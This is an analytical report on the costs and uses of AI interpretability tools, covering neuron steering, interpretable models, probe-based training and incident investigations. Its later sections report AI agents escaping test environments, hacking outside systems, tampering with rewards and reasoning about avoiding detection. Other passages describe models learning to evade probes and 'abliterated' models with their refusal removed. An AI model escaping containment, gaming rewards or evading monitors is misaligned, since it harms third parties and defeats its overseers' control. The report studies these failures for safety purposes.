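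Some researchers objected to the change of course, and one reply to the team's post argued that important scientific advances rarely come from choosing a useful goal in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability carries overhead but is judged against methods that have none, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods rather than whatever produces understanding. This is a reasonable criticism of research policy, and the DeepMind team itself is divided over how much open-ended work to support. It is less persuasive as advice to a product team, which has to bear the overhead and gets no credit for understanding that doesn't improve the product.

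### Steering with single neurons

In autumn 2026 two groups argued that researchers may not need autoencoders. Each neuron in a language model computes one number for each token, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activations. That fixed list can serve as a steering vector, like the direction dᵢ in an autoencoder. Training the model already produces these lists, so researchers don't have to train a second network.

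Interpretability researchers began by studying individual neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use each neuron for several concepts, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate them.

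Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the classic examples. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started interpreted only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

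A more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since even a vague description would help to pick a passage about Colorado out of a random selection. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

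Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, have tried using neurons to control models as well as to read them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, but that changing a single fact usually meant altering many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons in open models by what activated them and what they added to the output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

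The claims drew sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. But Potts has defended the field, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

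Potts and Hilton were responding to the essay, which came out before the two November studies. Those studies answer part of the complaint about evidence, but Hilton's point still applies: knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing how millions of them produce a reply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another doubt, important for safety, that the descriptions may work well on ordinary text but fail on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns that a model has to learn during the conversation. Nobody outside the labs can check whether the findings hold for the labs' closed models.

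### What neurons would save

If neurons can replace autoencoders, the upfront cost falls because labs don't have to train an autoencoder or store terabytes of activations for it. They would still have to pay to label the neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons. At the prices that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured or projected, labelling them all once would cost about $10,000 with a small language model, or $200,000 with GPT-5.4. Goodfire's agents run experiments on each neuron, so their descriptions probably cost more.

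In the earlier worked example, computing, storage and labelling made up $500,000 of the $3 million upfront cost. Even if using neurons instead of autoencoders eliminated all of that, the break-even point would fall only from 100 corrections to 84. If it also saved the work of two engineers, the upfront cost would fall to $1.5 million and the break-even point to 50. The remaining engineers would still have to build the serving software, choose the neurons and check for side effects. A new model would need new labels, but these would cost less than new autoencoders.

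Developers using popular open models can already avoid much of the cost of training autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a public collection of interpretability tools, offers Google's Gemma Scope suites and autoencoders that outside researchers have trained for newer models, including Gemma 4. Developers who can write contrasting examples don't need an autoencoder at all, because they can steer with difference-in-means. That method has had a low upfront cost for years, yet product teams have still preferred prompts and fine-tuning, so the price of autoencoders can't be the main obstacle to steering.

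### Who steers models outside the laboratory

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into almost every conversation because researchers had strengthened one autoencoder feature. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a Goodfire tool that went further by letting people search Llama 3's features and adjust them. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated both the demo interface and the API behind it.

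Goodfire can still steer very large models. On the Latent Space podcast, its staff made the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 use Gen-Z slang by switching on a feature at several layers, and the model continued to use its software tools correctly. This was also a demonstration, whereas the company's best-known commercial deployment, at Rakuten, uses autoencoder features to detect personal data and doesn't steer anything. Anthropic used autoencoder features to study Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card, but finds them unwieldy for that purpose because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them unrelated to safety.

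No leading lab has publicly confirmed that it uses autoencoder features to steer a commercial model in everyday service. OpenAI's interest may be growing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Such talks cost little and may lead to research rather than products.

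The most widespread use of this kind of edit is to stop models from refusing requests, which labs would rather prevent. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have "abliterated" in their names. Their makers have removed the direction associated with refusal, so the models will attempt almost anything. Some have millions of downloads. The makers are mostly individuals with small budgets, which shows that an edit to a model's internals can spread quickly when it needs little data and one direction has a large effect. Prompting is a poor substitute here because the model is likely to refuse the instruction too. People who want an uncensored model may also tolerate somewhat worse answers, which is harder for a company with paying customers.

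For most product corrections, steering is not yet better or cheaper than the alternatives. Prompting costs less and usually works better, and where a prompt is too easy to override, the lab can fine-tune with equipment it already has. Neurons and AI agents are lowering the cost of steering, but a product team still has reason to use it only when its ordinary methods can't fix a fault. The clearest example so far of such a fault is the sycophancy in OLMo 3. Fel and colleagues used the direction they had found to change the model's training, so the finished model needed no steering.

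## Models built or trained to be interpretable

Fel and colleagues changed only one stage of an existing model's training. A developer can instead pay for interpretability from the start, by designing and training a network around concepts that people understand. The developer then doesn't need a separate autoencoder, but has to spend the money before knowing how good the model will be. A less drastic option is to keep an ordinary network and use its internal signals to guide fine-tuning.

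### A network built around named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up. The company was founded in 2023 and has a team of nine, according to *Guide Labs*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the model.

Guide Labs began by labelling the training data. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with words for their topic, purpose and tone. Guide Labs grouped the resulting 500 million tags into 33,732 concepts, then trained a small model to recognise these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. In a blind test covering only 34 concepts, people rated how well names for a concept fitted a list of its characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98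 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

In an ordinary language model, the final activations go straight to the part that scores each possible token. Guide Labs inserted a concept module between the two, which splits the activations h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the total contribution of the labelled concepts, û is the total contribution of about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Each concept has its own direction, and the module sets the strength of that direction at each token.

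Suppose h is (3, 4), the sum of (1.8, 0.9) from a cooking concept, (1, 3) from unlabelled concepts and a remainder of (0.2, 0.1). If the output weights for the word "pasta" are (1, 0.5), these parts add 2.25, 2.5 and 0.25 to its score, for a total of 5. A developer can see that the cooking concept contributed 2.25, and could remove it to lower the score to 2.75. But this explains only the last step. The layers that produced the cooking part are as hard to understand as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

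The three parts always add up to h, so the model could rely entirely on the remainder. To discourage this, Guide Labs switches the remainder off at random during training. It also penalises the module if it misses labelled concepts, reconstructs h badly or duplicates labelled concepts in the unlabelled ones. In the finished base model, concepts accounted for about 88% of the strength of each prediction. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which somebody still has to interpret.

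Even a model designed this way was hard to steer at first. Madsen and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 2 for how well they combined a chosen concept with good writing. After pretraining, steering scored 1.02, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the steering score to 1.15, about the same as the prompting score before this training.

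### Does the penalty grow with the model?

Guide Labs trained two types of model, each with and without the concept module, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. One type was autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time, as most chatbots do. The other was a diffusion model like Steerling, which starts with a block of blanks and fills them in. The company compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

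*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described interpretability as a fixed tax, after finding only small differences between paired models of three sizes. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the larger study, also concludes that interpretable models have a slightly higher loss but that the gap doesn't widen as models grow.

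The fitted curves show the gap in loss between models with and without the module narrowing as compute grows. With ten times as much compute, the loss of the autoregressive models fell by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues think the gap narrowed partly because the module put the smallest models at a disadvantage, since it made up 89% of the parameters in a network of 10 million.

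The compute budgets listed for these comparisons run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs describes the study as spanning three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

Steerling used far more, about 7.6 × 10²² operations. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that Guide Labs had forecast from the small models. This is good evidence that a developer can predict roughly how well an interpretable model will perform before training it, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same data and compute.

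Comparisons with other companies' models are only rough, because the models differed in training data as well as compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but scored ten points below LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model trained with about twice its compute. After Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on another set of tests, while five competitors averaged 45.4%. Madsen and colleagues blame some of Steerling's weakness in mathematics and coding on too few training examples.

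In August, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) examined whether the concepts themselves improve with scale. Larger models were better at recognising labelled concepts and keeping them separate from unlabelled ones, while more training data brought each concept's direction closer to the meaning of its name. Forecasts of these properties were less reliable than forecasts of loss. Guide Labs reports that Steerling separated its concepts better than predicted. It did better than the forecast based on compute alone, but worse than the forecast from a formula that treats model size and data separately and fits the small models better. That formula predicted an overlap score of 0.62, where lower is better, and Steerling scored 1.55.

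### What the module adds to the bill

Madsen and colleagues estimate that an ordinary network needs 6P + 12LdN operations per training token, where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the number of activations in a layer's output and N the length of the text. The module adds 12dn operations for n labelled concepts, plus a smaller number for the unlabelled ones. As networks grow, P increases much faster than d, so the module's share of the total falls.

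The table applies the full formula to a training run of 1.2 trillion tokens. It assumes that the GPUs process tokens at the same rate as in Steerling's pretraining, which took about 161,000 A100 GPU-hours, and that each GPU-hour costs $2.

| Size of the ordinary network | Cost without the module | Extra cost of the module | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | $65,000 | $6,300 | 9.7% |
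| 5 billion parameters | $221,000 | $9,800 | 4.4% |

Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens of text with a 0.6-billion-parameter annotator takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2% of Steerling's training compute. A lab can reuse the labels whenever it trains on the same text, so r, the share of the investment that carries over to the next model, should be higher than for autoencoders.

The higher loss could cost much more than the module's own operations. Among the ordinary autoregressive models, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.06. To make up for a loss that is 1% higher, a developer would therefore need 1.01^(1/0.06) times as much compute, or about 18% more. On a $500 million training run, that would cost $90 million, while the module's operations, at under 1% of the total, would cost less than $5 million.

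Nobody knows whether the gap stays fixed at the scale of the leading models, which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. That figure is about 130 times Steerling's training compute and 100,000 times the most compute at which Guide Labs can compare models with and without the module.

### Guiding what an ordinary model learns

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training without redesigning the network, an approach it calls intentional design in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire would examine what the model is about to learn from each example, without waiting for test results, and let the developer accept only part of it.

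Training a model on correct mathematics written in pirate slang would improve its mathematics but also teach it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire measures how far each training update would push the model along each feature of a sparse autoencoder. Automatic labels identify the features for pirate speech. Deleting those features' directions from the update fails because the model learns to produce the slang another way, but Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem.

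Goodfire concedes that a developer could fix this example by ordinary means, such as rewriting the solutions without the slang. The method would be more useful when nobody can see the problem in the data, as with OLMo 3's sycophancy.

Anthropic's persona vectors are a simpler way to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues prompted models to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. They subtracted the mean activations in the second case from those in the first to get a vector for the trait. They added this vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

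Adding flattery during training can prevent the model from learning it, because the vector makes a change that the weights would otherwise have to make. Suppose the training data has a flattery level of 3 and the model is at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would alter the weights until the model reached 3. If the developer adds 2 along the flattery direction, the model already matches the data's level of flattery, so training does little to make it more flattering. When the developer removes the vector, flattery returns to about 1, and the model keeps the other things it has learned.

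In experiments on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this limited the growth of unwanted traits and did less damage to general ability than steering the finished model. It needs only a set of contrasting replies and a small change to the training software, but the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against.

### Rewarding a model with its own activations

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a model's replies, which is expensive when the scorer has to check facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to do most of this scoring more cheaply. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

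They had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out factual claims in Gemma's answers and check them with web searches. They used the results to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and they used those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

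Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes also need labelled examples and engineers to build them. Two engineers working on the system for a year would cost $1 million, at the $500,000 each assumed earlier. The savings would cover that after three training runs of this length, if the lab would otherwise have paid for a grader as expensive as Gemini.

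Gemma itself would be a cheaper grader. But when the researchers generated 256 possible responses to each suspected hallucination and picked the best, choosing by the probes' scores succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's written ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the facts that was missing from its written ratings.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 13 came from fixing or withdrawing false claims, and 35 from leaving these corrections in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. To get the full reduction, a developer has to keep running the monitor and generate 32 possible responses to each suspected error. The monitor and corrections alone reduced the original Gemma's hallucinations by roughly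 31%, so about half the benefit didn't need reinforcement learning.

Side effects were small. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while its other scores barely changed. It made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vague. But Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so consistent grading mistakes could have gone unnoticed despite the researchers' manual checks.

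### Can training ruin the signal?

If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects flattery, training can lower the penalty by reducing flattery or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. In the second case, the model still flatters users and the probe no longer works. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that is penalised for thinking about cats and comes to represent cats along a different direction in its activations. The risk is greater when the unwanted behaviour also earns a reward, as cheating often does. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum discussion of Goodfire's plans, calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique".

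Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail in this way. It mainly guards against this by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the new model's text, but training doesn't change the copy, so the new model can raise its score only by writing different text. The hallucination probes remained useful after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations.

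This reply answers the most direct form of the objection, but a frozen probe can still make mistakes. The model may learn to write text that the probe wrongly scores as good, just as it can learn to exploit any other imperfect grader. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might overcome their safeguards. Fel and colleagues' sycophancy probe also lost some accuracy during training, though fitting a new probe fixed the problem.

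Persona vectors carry less of this risk because they don't penalise the trait's direction. Steerling has a similar problem, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, the module can improve its predictions by letting a concept labelled "sports" also carry hidden information about gender. The module's arithmetic would still be exact, but the label would mislead anyone who relied on it. Guide Labs tries to prevent this by using the correct labels in place of the module's own estimates during part of the training.

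A lab that trains on internal signals may also find it harder to use interpretability as an independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a lab could use slower, more thorough ones for a single test before release. Goodfire admits that this solution is still hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions could miss the same problems. A lab may therefore not be able to use one probe for both training and monitoring. If it has to build separate tools, it can't spread the cost of each over as many uses.

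### Why a large lab would hesitate to go first

Steerling shows that a new design can be hard to test in advance. When Guide Labs tested its training schedule on small models, it looked slightly better than the alternative. Over the full run, the schedule hid too much of the text from the model, and Steerling's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Late in training, its labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to overlap, which the small tests hadn't revealed. Guide Labs repaired much of the damage by training on another 150 billion tokens. A similar problem at a leading lab could delay a flagship model and waste far more money.

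Competitors that train ordinary models avoid this risk, and they can copy the published method later if it works. A lab could reduce the risk by adding concepts to an existing model during fine-tuning, although Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from that. Persona vectors and probe-based rewards are even easier to try, because they start from an ordinary pretrained model and the lab can go back to the previous version if the results are poor.

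Customers are beginning to get access to these methods. In June 2026, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a platform for using and steering Steerling, as an invitation-only research preview, and it is looking for companies with which to develop specialised models. Goodfire is further along commercially. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and won its first "blue-chip customers". Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists intentional model design as one of two main uses of its platform, but that category includes monitoring as well as training, and Rakuten's system only monitors. Among the leading labs, Anthropic has helped to develop persona vectors, but the published experiments used other companies' open models. Labs disclose so little about how they train their commercial models that outsiders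 can't tell whether any use these methods to do so.

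## Using interpretability to investigate incidents and faulty training

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals instead of using fine-tuning, which might have stopped the behavior without revealing its cause.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation of a conversation in which a model replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. The researchers used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak, misleading clues that the user's first language was Russian. The reply didn't depend on the word "vodka". Russian already appeared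 in the descriptions of earlier words, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. The model's activations consistently represented the new language well before the model wrote anything in it.

This led the researchers to the training data, where they found malformed examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. A model trained on such pairs does better if it can guess the user's original language from small clues in the English, which would explain the behaviour.

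A simple program that checked whether each reply was in the same language as its prompt could have found the same examples, but someone would first have had to suspect the data. The descriptions gave the researchers a reason to suspect it. With OLMo 3's sycophancy, by contrast, a careful reader of the data would have found almost nothing wrong.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activations from those paragraphs alone. The paragraphs therefore help the reconstructor only if they contain information about the activations.

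The training loss is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original list of activations, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ. For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.08. If that error is typical, and guessing the average activations every time would typically give an error of 0.4, then the descriptions capture 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 80%, of the variation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, because the right answer is known. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that bring the reconstructor closest to the original. This objective doesn't require readable English, and two copies trained from scratch produce nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalise the verbaliser if its writing drifts too far. After training on the summaries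 alone, the pair typically captures 30–40% of the variation, and the finished versions capture 60–80%.

The descriptions can be wrong. For example, if a text refers to a royal dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

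Researchers can test a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, so the descriptions are connected to what the model does but don't capture the whole plan.

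The best evidence that natural language autoencoders help with diagnosis comes from a test on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents with the autoencoders succeeded more often than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the problem.

### What the tool costs to build and use

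The computation required can be roughly estimated from the method. The lab has to generate each description token by token, then train both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on it. The reconstructor needs only the layers up to the one under study. If those layers make up two-thirds of the model, each description token takes about twice as much computation as a token of ordinary training.

Suppose a lab trains on a million lists of activations, with eight descriptions of 200 tokens for each. That takes as much computation as ordinary training on 3.2 billion tokens. At the fine-tuning prices quoted earlier, it would cost about $1,300 for a model with 8 billion parameters and $80,000 at the highest price listed for OpenAI's models. The lab can spend more, but with diminishing returns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of the variation captured rises roughly with the logarithm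 of the number of training steps. If going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds ten percentage points, adding another ten would require continuing to 100,000.

Both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so a lab probably has to train a new pair for each new model, though it can reuse the code and the summaries. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models, so other developers can avoid part of the cost.

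Describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation takes 200,000 tokens of text, which costs about $5 at $25 per million tokens. A lab can easily afford that when investigating five puzzling conversations, but it would be too expensive for monitoring all of a chatbot's traffic. An activation probe costs almost nothing to run on that traffic.

Anthropic also has a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens, which multiplies a layer's activations by a fixed table of numbers to show which concepts the layer represents. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning and still needs only one table per layer. The lens produces words rather than explanations, so an investigator has to do more of the interpretation.

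### When models entered outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment. Hundreds of them had hacked Hugging Face, and according to Goodfire they were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs of its own models. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

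That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no further cases as serious as the first four.

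Anthropic found all four incidents by searching text, without using interpretability. Interpretability became relevant when Anthropic had to explain them. A model that attacks a real company because it represents its environment as a simulation needs a different correction from one that represents the environment as real and attacks anyway. The transcript may not show which happened, because a model can write one thing while its activations represent another.

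Anthropic's preliminary explanation, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, was that the models used motivated reasoning to explain away signs that the internet was real, and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. To test this, the company was inspecting the models' internal states and rerunning the models with small changes to their environment. The reruns need no interpretability. If a model stops when the prompt no longer mentions a simulation, for example, investigators have learned something about the cause.

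Anthropic's investigators had already seen that activations can add information. Anthropic reported in its summary of natural language autoencoders that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

People outside the company also began to ask for such evidence. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5. The model had recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they weren't. The office had earlier asked for evidence beyond the transcripts, and it complained that Anthropic's reply didn't rule out this kind of self-deception. Anthropic has also given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation, for an initial eight weeks. A lab that expects such questions has a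 reason to pay for diagnosis even when it could fix the fault without it.

### Most of the repair work used other methods

Anthropic suspects that the incidents were partly due to faulty reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and automatic scoring systems it uses in training. Some of these environments rewarded cheating.

Anthropic had struggled with this before the summer. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff diagnosed these problems by reading what the model wrote. Anthropic then discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from an earlier version.

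By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the software, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, as programmers had done with Coverity's warnings, and left bad environments in training.

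To test its theory, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. Observing what the trained model did gave Anthropic strong evidence that such training can cause dangerous behaviour, but didn't show that it caused these four incidents.

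Anthropic has also made training-based fixes cheaper. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), researchers gave Claude ten categories of fault to fix, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations. Working on one at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. It found a fix for each that improved the relevant benchmarks without lowering the abilities the researchers measured.

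If an AI agent can find a working fix by trial and error, a developer has less need to know the cause. But this method needs a benchmark to test fixes against, and Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new to have one. Nobody is likely to have a benchmark ready for faults like the sudden replies in Russian or the summer's break-ins. The researchers also didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

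### Anthropic and OpenAI change their priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on trying to explain completely how neural networks work by breaking models into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), a researcher on the team, wrote that it now concentrates more on research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is working on detecting misaligned thinking that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

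One reason Lindsey gives is the investigations, which often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. The team has put a lot of work into the recent ones. Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

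This second trend raises b in the break-even rule. Reading a transcript is cheap, and as long as it reveals most faults, interpretability can prevent few additional losses. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, transcripts reveal less and the advantage of reading activations grows. The summer's incidents are a one-off loss, but this advantage should increase with each more capable model unless labs find a way to keep reasoning visible.

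Part of OpenAI's response to its own breaches was to consider buying Goodfire, a startup backed by its main rival, Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were scrambling to understand what had gone wrong.

A price of $5 billion would be four times the valuation at which Goodfire raised $150 million. Corrections alone couldn't justify it, because in the earlier example with b at $30,000, the lab gains $60,000 from each correction, and OpenAI would need more than 83,000 corrections to recover the money. A buyer at that price would be paying mainly for scarce researchers and the chance that their methods become essential, and perhaps to keep the researchers from a competitor.

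OpenAI has also built interpretability into its routine monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an AI agent that investigates, further automated investigation, and finally people. The system is economical in the same way as the cascades at Google and Anthropic, but it monitors the lab's own agents instead of its customers.

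### What is known about spending

No leading lab's spending on interpretability appears to be public. Author lists give only a hint of team size, since they can include people who helped for a week and leave out engineers who maintain the tools. The paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, including three equal lead authors, and eight people at Google DeepMind signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

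Spending on computing is better documented. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

In September the company proposed that the public should be able to see where such resources go. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures, with a snapshot of the company's own figures for each: how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Even if every lab published its division of computing, that would be a poor guide to spending on interpretability. A team that used $10 million of computing a year would account for 0.025% of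 Anthropic's current annual rate of spending, and the measure would leave out the team's salaries, which might cost more than its computing.

Goodfire sells its tools through a platform called Silico, which has versions for language models, life sciences and robotics. Whether any leading lab has paid for these tools, and how much, doesn't seem to be public.

After the breaches became a concern across the industry, visible spending went mostly to containment. Anthropic moved high-risk tests to more secure environments and built a classifier that stops a model from trying to escape. Even before July, it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than seven times as many people as wrote the autoencoder paper.

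### How much a diagnosis could save

The three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February give a rough estimate of the cost of restarting a run. The company spent about $109 million a day in the third quarter. Josh You estimates that this spending grows fourfold each year, so it would have been around $54 million a day in February, half a year earlier. The Mythos Preview run's share of the company's computing isn't known, but each 1% would have cost about $1.6 million over the three days.

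A diagnosis that prevents one such repeat is therefore worth at least that much, or about $8 million if the run used 5% of the computing. Whether the Opus 4.6 diagnosis cost less depends mainly on how long the researchers spent on it, which Anthropic doesn't appear to have published.

Retraining without a diagnosis can also cost more than one repeated run. If the lab had left the malformed pairs in the data, retraining on it could have taught the model the same habit again, and later its successor too. Removing the bad examples benefits every later model that uses the data. The share r that carries over is therefore high for the finding, even if the autoencoder that led to it is useless on the next model.

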